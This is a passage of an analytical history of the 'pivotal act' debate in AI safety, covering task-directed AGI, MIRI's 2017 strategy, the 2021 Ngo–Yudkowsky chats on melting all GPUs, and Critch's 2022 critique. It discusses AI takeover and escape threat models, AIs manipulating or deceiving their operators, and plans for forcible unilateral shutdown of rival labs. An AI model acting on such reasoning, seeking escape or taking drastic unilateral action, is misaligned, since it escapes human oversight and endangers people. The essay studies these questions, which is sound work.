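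The instruction is also hard to specify. Limiting an AI's knowledge of minds should make it less able to manipulate its operators, but the same AI has to copy minds accurately enough that the copies stay sane. Yudkowsky's list of open problems included how to specify a simulation good enough that the simulated person would not be psychotic.

### An AI that does limited tasks

The upload story uses a very capable AI that never has to decide what is good for humanity. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky described such a system as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom called it a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which acts by itself in pursuit of long-term goals. In March 2016, Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* set out research problems for this kind of AI. MIRI had recently become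 more interested in sponsoring technical work on the idea.

Yudkowsky thought a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided it notices that something is unclear. Its makers can limit its power, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Each task ends, so the genie has no reason to keep acquiring resources. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably easier than giving it a complete account of human values. He thought these advantages together might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

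An AI given a bounded task also has to carry it out in a bounded way. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that must paint all cars pink without turning everything it can reach into pink cars. The AI has to avoid unnecessary side effects and not try to get the highest possible score. It also has to be cautious about what counts as a car, because an unusual case might fit the wording of the order but not its purpose.

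Genies have the disadvantage that their operators keep giving them orders and may be tempted to order something selfish. Sovereigns carry this risk only while people are building them, because the programmers have no say once the system is running. In 2001 Yudkowsky had worried that power corrupts humans and had hoped that a designed mind would be free of the flaw. With a task AGI, humans keep the power, so the plan needs trustworthy operators as well as a safe machine.

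Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed that a genie would be much safer, and thought it would be at a great disadvantage. To show why, he proposed modifying any genie that is safe when it consults a human so that it consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would say. The modified system can work much faster. Christiano claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or the original genie would have failed anyway. He expected the wrong predictions to be mostly harmless, because predicting that a user would not order his own death does not require a subtle understanding of human values.

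Yudkowsky (2015) answered on 31 December that the claim was true "so long as nothing goes wrong". A human who has not seen the last 99 questions may respond differently from one who has, so the prediction may not match what the original genie would have heard. He also feared that a system looking for plans its user would approve might correctly predict approval of a plan that the user would approve only by mistake and that would kill him. He was far from certain that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build than a genie, putting the chance at more than 50%.

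Christiano's point that safety can slow an AI down explains why the task AGI and the pivotal act belong together. If safe AIs have to compete with careless ones for decades, a system that stops to ask its users about every important decision will lose. If the safe AI only has to complete one task, after which nobody can build a careless one, the slowness may not matter. In his definition, Yudkowsky asks anyone designing a limited AI to name such a task, something pivotal it could do without the things that make an AI dangerous. An AI that does nothing dangerous is easy to make, and he gave the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

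Yudkowsky extended the same reasoning to the AI's abilities in *Limited AGI*, an entry last updated in February 2017. He wrote that a system with limited tasks may need only limited powers. He linked this to a minimality principle, by which the first AGI should save the world with as little thinking as possible, and with the least dangerous kinds of thinking. He wanted an AI that never searches for dangerous plans, rather than one that finds them and has to be blocked. Such limits are hard to impose because more power helps with almost any goal, which gives an AI reason to acquire it, and because a general reasoner can often work out the skills its makers left out.

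### MIRI's strategy statement of 2017

MIRI adopted this plan as its picture of how things might go well. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, partly because AlphaGo had surpassed the best human Go players with few new ideas. They promised to explain their strategic views, including those on task-directed AGI, and recommended Dewey's paper in the meantime.

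The explanation came in the fundraising appeal of December 2017. MIRI began with the result it wanted and asked repeatedly what would most likely have led to it. In order, the steps are:

1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can and brings it about.
2. To do that well, it first needs a stable period.
3. Before the stable period, somebody has to end the acute risk period.
4. That requires a technology able to reduce the risk.
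5. The likeliest source of such a technology, soon enough, is task-directed AGI that automates a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
6. This AGI has to be aligned and to have no more capability than those tasks need.
7. The project that builds it needs a lead over others, high standards and a thorough understanding of how its system works.
8. Developers have to choose, early on, approaches to AGI that make this understanding possible.

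Steps 3 to 6 describe a pivotal act, though MIRI did not use the term here. MIRI presented the chain as the most plausible route to a good outcome but did not predict success, since even the most plausible route can be unlikely. In a footnote, it acknowledged that other routes also deserved some of the world's effort.

Most of the difficulty is in the seventh step. MIRI wanted a project that had strict security, kept its research secret, had enough resources, put alignment first and was committed to the common good. In the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a MIRI employee explained that trustworthy command meant that everyone understood the danger and non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. Commitment to the common good included enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. MIRI did not believe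 any existing project met all these conditions.

These conditions concern the project's character, and none requires the agreement of anyone outside it. A government that wanted to know whether the project deserved its trust would have had to break the secrecy that MIRI thought necessary. The statement allowed that a multinational collaboration might build the AGI, but did not address how other states would react on learning that somebody intended to end the acute risk period on their behalf. Dewey had wanted strategies to be resilient to this sort of government involvement.

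The technical condition was equally strict. Developers had to be able to explain what problem each part of the system was working on and why the whole was safe, much as security engineers explain why a program has no holes. MIRI doubted that anyone could add this understanding afterwards to most kinds of AGI without a delay of several years. Yet in its spring update it had shifted towards scenarios in which AGI resembled the machine learning of the day. Training produces most of the inner workings of such systems, and their developers largely cannot explain them. MIRI's own research addressed the eighth step, in the hope of making other approaches attractive to the people who would build AGI.

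The fundraising appeal had promised more detail on the strategy. When a commenter on the clarifications asked whether and when it would appear, the MIRI employee answered that a November 2018 update covered the organisation's own research. He said its views on what the world needed to do were partly sensitive, and MIRI had repeatedly failed to put them into words it felt comfortable publishing. He expected no major posts on strategy for the next six months. The commenter also asked how the plan had changed. To the commenter, MIRI seemed to have moved from one step, building a sovereign, to two, a task AGI and then a sovereign, and now perhaps to three, with a minimal aligned AGI before the task AGI. The commenter did not think MIRI had explained even the first change, and noted that another forum member, Wei Dai, had made the same complaint.

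## The 2021 MIRI conversations and "melt all GPUs"

Four years after MIRI promised a fuller account of its strategy, much of that account appeared in a chat log. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated by text chat on 5 and 8 September 2021, for at least three hours each day, while Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. The log appeared on LessWrong on 15 November, almost uncut. In a preface, Yudkowsky asked readers not to treat any one point as his main idea, because he argues about whatever the other person doubts. Ngo mostly doubted his claims about how minds work, so they spent most of their time on those and little on politics.

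### A window of three months to two years

Ngo began by agreeing that humans would find it very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky replied that in the best case, even if people had already overcome many other social difficulties, there would be a window of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI and could decide not to scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. After that, he argued, too many actors would have it, and one of them would destroy the world by turning up what he called its "intelligence dial".

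Somebody therefore has to use the AGI during the window to keep the world from ending when the window closes. Yudkowsky wanted the least dangerous and easiest act to align, but even that has to be very powerful.

When Ngo asked what turning up the dial meant, Yudkowsky said it meant running the system on more GPUs with higher loop limits. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero had such a dial, because anyone could make it search more deeply. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did not, which was one reason he doubted that the first AGI would look like GPT-3. The dial affects the length of the window, because any owner of an AGI could make it dangerous at any time if that took only more chips and a higher setting. If it took an enormous new training run, few organisations could afford one and outsiders might notice the preparations.

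Yudkowsky ruled out pivotal acts that don't need AI because people could perform them now if any existed. This argument is sound for acts that need only skill, but weaker for acts that need political will, since governments may agree to things after seeing AGI that they refuse beforehand. Ngo expected something like this, with people first using advanced AI to create great wealth and many scientific advances, and then taking the prospect of AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world, which would leave little time for attitudes to change.

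### Melting every GPU

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to "build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs". An AGI would design molecular-scale machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, and find and melt the GPUs while leaving everything else alone.

He chose the example because it is about as powerful, and about as far outside the Overton window, as any sufficient act would be. The nanosystems would have to operate all over the world and cope with very many complicated details, so aligning them would take a huge amount of work. He thought other acts would be easier to align.

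A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why building machines to melt GPUs should be much harder than building self-driving cars. The reader suggested training the machines to recognise GPUs, giving them simple rules for moving around, limiting what they could use to copy themselves, and perhaps steering them remotely. Another reader answered that the hard part is aligning the AI that designs the machines. The first reader replied that people could test the designs in simulations and isolated environments, and that the AI might need to know little beyond physics and chemistry. Ngo discussed a similar idea with Yudkowsky, who thought an AI that was good only at nanosystems might be possible, but that nobody would get one by default and he did not know how to build one.

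In the LessWrong comments, Yudkowsky said that the act would count if the machines melted all the GPU farms and also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". A commenter objected that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could learn what the machines look for and build AI chips that fool them. Another participant agreed that further moves might be necessary, but thought that whoever had such machines would be able to make them. The full example therefore requires continued enforcement after the initial destruction, which the phrase "melt all GPUs" leaves out, and somebody has to decide when to unlock the technology again.

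### The act Yudkowsky did not name

Yudkowsky said he had a different act in mind, which was easier to align but also outside the Overton window. He did not name it. The GPU example let him discuss the scale of the problem while assuring anyone outraged that he did not plan to melt their GPUs.

Yudkowsky's silence about the act he had in mind weakens the hope that a limited AI could do enough. Readers had only his word that some act was both strong enough and easier to align an AI for than melting all GPUs, and they could not judge how many people it would hurt. His silence does little harm to the argument that somebody needs a pivotal act, which rests on the short window and the lack of any act that people could perform unaided. If his undisclosed act turned out not to work, humanity would be in more trouble.

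The secrecy also made the conversation lopsided. When Ngo described AIs with restricted abilities, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with them, and remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. This was a fair question, but readers could not press him in the same way, because he based his standard for how capable the AI must be partly on an act they could not examine. The best clue to that act is his hope that humanity might survive by using a superintelligence only for "engineering nanosystems", which suggests that the act also depends on nanotechnology. A commenter asked whether he had a plan for telling the people who ought to know, and whether the act raised political problems like those of melting GPUs.

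Yudkowsky also withheld some of his views on AI design. In a follow-up log that appeared on 21 February 2022, he and Ngo discussed how much computation AGI would need, and he said he had specific ideas about how to build it. He explained that publishing such a theory does Earth a disservice if it is true, and that nobody can base a sound argument on it if it is false. This is a real dilemma for someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, but it means others have to take part of his confidence on trust.

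### Asking the AI to solve alignment

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would require so much alignment that it would make more sense to perform some other pivotal act first. He argued that an AI that engineers nanosystems is already lethally dangerous. An AI that solves alignment would probably also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both of these worse.

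Ngo hoped that solving intellectual problems would be safer than acting in the world. He expected AIs to become much better than humans at understanding things while remaining less "agentic", without large-scale goals or the ability to pursue them for long. He thought humans seek power partly because they evolved in harsh environments and in societies that rewarded it. Genes also carry very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general and flexible minds. He thought training an AI on mathematics or science would not create the same pressures.

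Yudkowsky answered that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because nearly everything it learns for red cars also works for blue ones. Similarly, he argued, an AI that learns to solve hard scientific problems will tend to learn general skills that would also help it take over the world. Humans developed nuclear power using abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. He said this was only what happens by default. He thought people could build almost any mind they liked with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that they would have only months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

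Yudkowsky was more hopeful about mathematics, and thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous. But as with the theorem-proving oracle on Arbital, he knew of no way to save the world with one. He thought science was riskier because humans have to judge the results, and because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. When Ngo suggested an AI that only interprets data from experiments it had no part in, Yudkowsky agreed it would be safer than one that ran its own, but knew of no pivotal act it could perform.

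Ngo then proposed an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves humans to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer if anyone could build it. But he said that the same AI, unchanged, would become the dangerous kind of planner if somebody gave it the real situation as its hypothetical one. He argued that the danger comes from how hard the plan is to find. A program that just printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" would be safe because it had done no difficult thinking. Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

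Soares later compared a powerful plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing in fog and redirecting itself when it meets mirrors. In this analogy, operators who switch the AI off or change its goal are like more fog and mirrors, so people are asking for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the operators. Soares suspected that Ngo might accept all this and still deny that the world needs such plans.

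Yudkowsky seemed to accept that human researchers can usefully work on alignment but cannot usefully attempt a pivotal act directly. A LessWrong commenter argued from this that there must be a range of ability that is enough for alignment research but not for a pivotal act, and that an AI in that range might do the research much faster than people. The commenter allowed that AI might pass through this range very quickly. I think this is the best argument for Ngo's proposal, but it shows only that the range exists. Yudkowsky could still answer that such an AI would be too hard to align or would not stay within the range for long.

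### Why an AI slightly smarter than humans would not do

Yudkowsky thought an AI would have to be noticeably better than people at nanoengineering to perform a large enough act. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do the act directly. The only decisive act he could imagine from somebody barely smarter than a human was building a Friendly AI, which he had once tried to set people up to do. Giving that job to an AI would be circular, because the AI would already have to be fully aligned.

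He also thought the danger begins at about this level. A "village idiot" AGI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. An AI might therefore become dangerous before it could save anyone.

This argument compares one mind with another and ignores how fast they run and how many there are. The fifty uploaded researchers in Yudkowsky's Arbital example needed to be faster than living people but not smarter, and he counted uploading them as pivotal. An AI slightly smarter than a human could presumably also run fast and in many copies. But the project would have chosen the people it uploaded, whereas nobody would know the AI's goals, and more copies would make it more dangerous as well as more useful. His objection to weaker AIs therefore seems to depend as much on whether they can be trusted as on what they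 can do.

In the February log, Ngo argued that narrow AI could make a lot of progress in science before AGI arrived. He expected AIs to become better at research than village idiots, who already have general intelligence. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI stopped improving somewhere between village idiots and Einsteins, since their brains are very similar. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stop below the village idiot. He compared GPT-3 to academics who rearrange scientific sentences into new papers without discovering anything.

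Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to think of a test on which they would predict different results. Ngo suggested giving someone at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing the person's answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned economics from textbooks, and that it would be fairer to have the person read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation. Yudkowsky also did not trust the review system, so an AI that wrote well-reviewed papers would not settle the matter either. Ngo said this made it harder to find such a test.

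Ngo also asked what kind of thinking it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said it would mean discarding old generalisations, finding new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask, in fields where simulating a billion training examples is impractical. He said DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before because its protein-folding program, AlphaFold, could not do this. He could imagine an AI doing science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he did not expect it. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump, but he also came to expect AGI later, with more time to do useful things with narrow AI first.

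### Monitoring, demonstrations and the nuclear precedent

In September, Ngo had also listed two political acts. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either worrying that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not behave like this in history books, and that any monitoring they would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He added that the plan relied so little on AI that people could carry it out now if it were possible. He asked readers not to try, because it "backfires badly".

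The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs frightening enough to make the main decision-makers hold back AI progress. Yudkowsky said that sufficiently compelling arguments amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align. His reply works better against arguments than against demonstrations. An AI that talks a president into a policy is using a dangerous skill, but an experiment in which a contained AI tries to deceive its operators does not require it to persuade anyone, because observers can check what happened. They might still do nothing, but that is a political problem, largely separate from whether anyone can align a highly persuasive AI.

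Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would find both acts inadequate, and he did not defend them at length. He thought he and Yudkowsky were both better at discussing minds than geopolitics, and he was less comfortable making public claims about geopolitics. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages, but Yudkowsky was reluctant because the rest would then make less sense.

In the February log, Ngo thought the best political responses would become clear only when people knew more about how AI develops. For example, limits on computing power had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning, and nobody could have planned nuclear arms control well without knowing how uranium enrichment works. He also suggested that a 1930s Yudkowsky, told how the next 80 years with nuclear weapons would go, would have called the account "insanely optimistic" and predicted that people would soon be building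 bombs in their back yards.

Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, and gave reasons that do not carry over to AI. Not every country could mine uranium, centrifuges remained hard to build, and the few great powers did not want the weapons to spread. Nobody had an incentive to start a nuclear war, whereas AGI would be very profitable. He compared AGI to a bomb that produces a stream of gold but ignites the atmosphere if its owner turns the stream up past some unpredictable point. Ngo replied that nuclear power was rather like a stream of gold, and Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear plant has no unlabelled dial that yields more and more wealth until it destroys the world.

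Yudkowsky also pointed to bioweapons, which countries had banned by treaty without success. Carl Shulman, another participant, said that those treaties had no verification provisions because the major powers did not care much about bioweapons, whereas verification of nuclear and chemical weapons had worked. The equivalent for AI would be for governments to sign unenforced safety principles and then all build AGI dangerously. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

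They came closest to agreement on chips. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, so 1,000 chips could do work that had once taken 44,000. Yudkowsky accepted that if governments controlled all the chips for training neural networks and there were no more public GPU farms, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for those seven years, provided that nobody was tempted to turn it up and its dangerous settings were clearly labeled. He also worried that another breakthrough like deep learning would force governments to control individual GPUs, but Ngo did not expect one. Despite these conditions, Yudkowsky had described how governments might delay the danger for years without using a superhuman AI.

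Soares thought they disagreed about whether AI systems would develop a deep generality that quickly turned them from harmless to dangerous, and about how easily politics or harmless AI could end the acute risk period. He thought progress on the second question depended on Ngo working out some governance strategies. Ngo agreed that he should come up with concrete plans he was excited about. He said this was in some sense already his full-time job, and expected it to take quite a long time.

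### Who would control the AGI

A LessWrong commenter on the September log raised a problem that the two men had barely discussed. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government or a coalition to back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted and force it to use the AGI for other purposes.

Yudkowsky replied that a team able to make nanomachines that find and melt GPUs could probably get the machines to melt other things without much more difficulty, or credibly threaten to. But he did not see how any team would realistically get that far, even if somebody solved alignment. He did not think any of the current owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,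 might form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He called this a further sociological problem, which looked much less impossible than alignment but which he did not know how to solve.

The commenter doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would face great legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying other people's property without their consent. The commenter also feared that even if somebody miraculously solved alignment, the world might still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics. A reader answered that people would hesitate to threaten a country whose ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

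The threat may work, but it gives up much of the appeal of a limited act. MIRI had wanted an AGI that performed only a few specified tasks. To deter governments, a team must keep its machines ready for use against whatever those governments value, which makes it a military power. Rivals who expected this would have reason to attack the project before it finished, much as Hanson's 2008 argument about total war implied.

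### Bombing chip factories and the new definition

Another commenter asked about a simpler act, launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky said this would be big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or algorithms would have improved enough for the old GPU farms to run an AGI. He said the world would be different by then, but not obviously better.

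The commenter replied that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give people between 5 and 20 times as long to solve alignment. The arithmetic is right, but the commenter counted the whole delay as useful research time. A nuclear attack on industry around the world would do terrible harm and might leave people unable to do research. Yudkowsky's reply, however, depends on people wasting the time. If they used it to solve alignment, the bombing would have changed the outcome after all.

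The exchange showed that people disagreed about what "pivotal" meant. The Arbital entry still counted disasters as well as successes, and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues objected that people almost always used the word for ways of saving the world. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but few people used the term, and it still shared the word "pivotal" with the bad ones.

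On 16 November 2021, the day after the log appeared, the colleague limited the entry to events that make a large positive difference. The colleague used "existential catastrophes" for events that make a large negative difference, and "astronomically significant events" for both kinds.

A commenter concluded that under the new definition, bombing the factories was a borderline case and every good pivotal act depended on solving alignment. Yudkowsky's side replied that the definition did not require a good pivotal act to depend on solving alignment, citing nanomachines that melt GPU farms and prevent new ones. But somebody would still have to align the AI that designed those machines, so the commenter was right about most of the examples in practice.

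The new definition made conversations clearer, but it counts an act as pivotal only if it succeeds. A team that tries to melt the world's GPUs and starts a war instead has not performed a pivotal act. Anyone deciding whether to try must therefore consider how likely the attempt is to succeed and what happens to everyone else if it fails.

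## Critch's case against pivotal act intentions, April 2022

On 19 April 2022, Andrew Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the earlier argument had concerned what would happen once somebody performed a pivotal act. Critch asked what happens in the years beforehand, inside and around an organisation that plans to perform one. He knew the people he was arguing with, having been a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 before moving to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. By then he was running a start-up, Encultured AI, and doing research at the Center about one day a week.

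Critch objected specifically to plans in which developers use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, a narrower target than his title suggests. He described four ways they might try. They could hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone. They could flood the media with machine-written campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means. Or they could demonstrate some frightening power and tell competitors to stop "or else". Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act on Arbital, uploading fifty researchers, involves none of these, so most of Critch's objections don't apply to it.

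Critch had heard dozens of people argue for such plans. Some were half joking. At events for effective altruists and rationalists, someone would say that a certain lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then back down when pressed. Critch wanted less of this joking because it could badly frighten anyone who took it seriously. But at least a dozen people did not back down. They told him that AGI labs should of course shut down other AGI labs, that it was "the only morally right thing for them to do", and that they would have to use force because it would not happen otherwise.

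Critch did not name these people or say where they worked. He believed the leading companies rejected the idea, so he was mostly arguing with advocates who had no lab of their own. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this might be especially bad, because urging labs one can barely influence to attack each other does harm and probably achieves nothing.

### How planning an attack changes an organisation

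Critch asked readers to imagine hiring for such a project. Its staff would have to adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. He expected the staff to become suspicious of each other too. As the team grew and people moved between it and other organisations, its members would know each other less well and their sense of "us" would weaken. A new employee with ordinary doubts would start to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the team did get hold of a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

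The prediction about haste matters most, because haste would endanger the kind of project MIRI hoped for in 2017, one whose managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. A team that has prepared for years for one decisive moment, and thinks its rivals are about to catch up, is unlikely to show that restraint. But Critch presented his list as a prediction and gave no examples of organisations that had gone wrong in this way. Armies and intelligence services keep hostile plans for decades without falling apart, partly because a state funds them and takes responsibility for what they do. A private company would lack that support.

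John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, did not dispute the harms but thought Critch had answered the wrong question. He thought the question was whether aiming at a unilateral act reduces the chance of extinction more than aiming at a joint one, and Critch had listed problems with the unilateral route without comparing the two. Wentworth considered a unilateral act a far easier problem even with those difficulties, and one participant put its advantage at several orders of magnitude. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without the intentions that have to come before it. He argued that nobody can build such a project without causing fear and panic in other labs.

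This dispute depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a unilateral act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan for such an act has a 1% chance of working and saves everyone if it does, but spreads fear that cuts humanity's chances by a tenth if it fails. If humanity had a 20% chance without the plan, that chance drops to 18% when the plan fails, so trying it lowers the overall chance to about 18.8%. If humanity had only a 1% chance to begin with, trying the plan raises it to about 1.9%. The plan is therefore harmful if humanity's prospects are fairly hopeful and worth trying if they are nearly hopeless, as Yudkowsky believed they were.

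Another commenter agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but wanted a norm that good people who happen to build an AI capable of one should use it. The commenter argued that this need not start a race, because good people should be just as happy if another good team gets there first, and bad people ignore norms anyway. But each team has to decide which of the others are good. A team that trusts itself and doubts its rival has as much reason to race as before. The rival, which knows about the norm, has reason to be afraid even though nobody founded a company to commit a pivotal act.

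### Showing outsiders the evidence

Critch then examined the reasoning behind these plans. He accepted its premises about extinction and unsafe rivals, but reworded one of them. The usual version warned of what happens if "the group" that develops AGI first allows other projects to keep running. Critch preferred "the world" to "the group", because he did not think the decision belonged to one company. He rejected the conclusion that the first developer should attack the others' hardware, since it could show outsiders the evidence and get their help with regulation. He thought this outreach could begin before AGI, because a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way.

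Critch was right that the conclusion does not follow from the two premises, since it also needs the premise that nobody outside the company will stop the other projects in time. Most of the people he was answering would have added this premise at once, so a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called them pessimists about institutions and denied that they had committed a fallacy. The same reader complained that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, but agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm. Another commenter suspected that many supporters of pivotal acts thought such acts would probably fail but considered regulation even less likely to work, perhaps because some founders of the field were libertarians.

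Wentworth gave the pessimists their main example, gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly to study it. He wrote that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating this work and had seen plenty of frightening results, but still had not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, because people know what a plague looks like but the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and because gain-of-function research, unlike AI, offers no giant economic reward. He asked Critch to explain how a lab's demonstration would lead the world's governments to act together. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in a separate reply and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, because that should be "vastly simpler". Someone else asked Critch for three of the "many viable options" for regulation he had mentioned, since he had not named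 any.

One reader objected to the comparison, arguing that a government may react more strongly to an AI able to overthrow it than to a modified virus, which mainly threatens individual people. Another answered that COVID-19 had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China. In a later discussion, a commenter objected to drawing confident conclusions from one discouraging case without checking similar ones. Someone also questioned Wentworth's demand for an exact model, saying that John von Neumann had clever, explicit models of nuclear strategy and that the United States would have started a nuclear war if it had followed his advice. By then the United States had begun denying China the chips used to train AI, which one participant took as proof that it already treated AI differently from virology.

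Events have since weakened the example. The United States had already imposed a moratorium on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017. In early 2025, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described President Trump as poised to ban the research by executive order. Wain-Hobson, in *Biosomething*, later discussed a journal article about the executive order on "dangerous" gain-of-function research. So a government can restrict research that its practitioners defend. But an executive order binds only one government, a later president can withdraw it, and this one came about five years after the pandemic began. That is far too slow for Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, unless the frightening evidence arrives well before AGI does, which Critch was counting on.

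About a year after the post, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his comment, because the world had moved at least slightly closer to governments stopping work on more capable AI. He added that there was still no ban and that he did not expect one.

The evidence might also encourage AI development. One commenter expected impressive demonstrations to create much more economic pressure to build AI than political pressure to restrict it. In a later thread, another participant argued that people grasp the importance of advanced AI more easily than its danger, and cited OpenAI, whose founders had worried about AI and had at first hoped to make AGI open source. This is a serious problem for Critch's proposal, because a lab that tries to frighten officials may instead encourage them to compete. The effect may depend greatly on what the lab shows them, since seeing an AI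 design valuable drugs makes people want one, but seeing it deceive its operators gives them a reason to hold back.

Critch thought the pessimism had a social cause. In the same thread he asked whether people on LessWrong had systematically discounted everyone else's judgement, and so had planned more drastic actions than they would have if they had expected help. He said that Uber drivers and academics he met by chance easily understood why something smarter than humans might be dangerous. A member of the LessWrong team replied that nobody doubted outsiders could understand this. He said the question was what they did next, and that many seemed to start building more capable AI. He thought the community had more often trusted outsiders too much than too little, citing OpenAI and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

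### Who should hold the weapons

Critch separated two ideas about emergency tools for destroying AI hardware. Idea A ("for Alright") is that humanity should develop them. His example was non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices that people could deploy quickly over a wide area against an escaped AGI or an irresponsible nation building AGI unsafely. He thought such devices were much better than explosives or brainwashing campaigns. Idea B ("for Bad") is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools.

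Idea A is less peaceful than it may sound, because using such a device on an irresponsible nation means one country or group of countries attacking another's property, presumably without its consent.

Critch rejects Idea B partly because breaking into other people's property to destroy their machines is frightening in itself, and an AGI that recommends or carries out the attack might be deceiving its makers. One commenter pointed out that an AI trying to escape could make the obvious argument that its operators must let it out to stop all the bad AI companies. Another replied that a project whose AI could make such an argument had either already let it become far too capable or had solved alignment for limited systems. This reply is less convincing now that ordinary chatbots can argue about AI strategy in fluent English.

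His other reasons concern the effects of intending a pivotal act. He argues that a company that expects the winner to shut everyone else down will race harder, both to keep some control over the future and to make its own theory of safety prevail. The plan will also leak, because employees change jobs. Rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. Hanson had warned in 2008 that talk of total war could bring one about, and Critch adds an explanation of how such talk reaches the other side.

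One commenter doubted that the intention made much difference, because companies already had overwhelming incentives to race. The commenter also suggested that a company might not get to choose whether its AGI performed a pivotal act. An aligned AGI would need a general aversion to terrible side effects, and an AGI that knowingly let somebody else destroy the world would hardly be aligned. If so, rivals would have almost as much to fear from a company that had sincerely renounced pivotal acts. But fear of sabotage still adds to the commercial pressure. A company that falls behind in an ordinary race loses customers, while one that expects sabotage also stands to lose its hardware and any say in what happens next, so it has more reason to cut corners on safety.

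Yudkowsky answered that Idea A "sounds obviously impossible in real life". If Critch managed it, Yudkowsky would give him credit and change how he talked about pivotal acts. Until then, it seemed to him a fairy tale about what people would not have to do in a brighter world. Critch replied that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side, but that he did not think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. As this concession shows, Critch's case did not require him to think institutions would probably succeed. He could think the odds were poor and still believe that people inside the world should try to improve them, since their attitudes affect those odds.

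Another commenter defended acting first and consulting people later, arguing that a fire department is not a government but should still put out an immediate fire before asking everyone's opinion. The comparison supports Critch's position at least as much. People let firefighters break down their doors because the town set up the fire department in advance and decided what it may do. Under Idea A, humanity would set up something like this for AI, whereas Idea B is like a building company secretly preparing to demolish its competitors' houses in case they catch fire.

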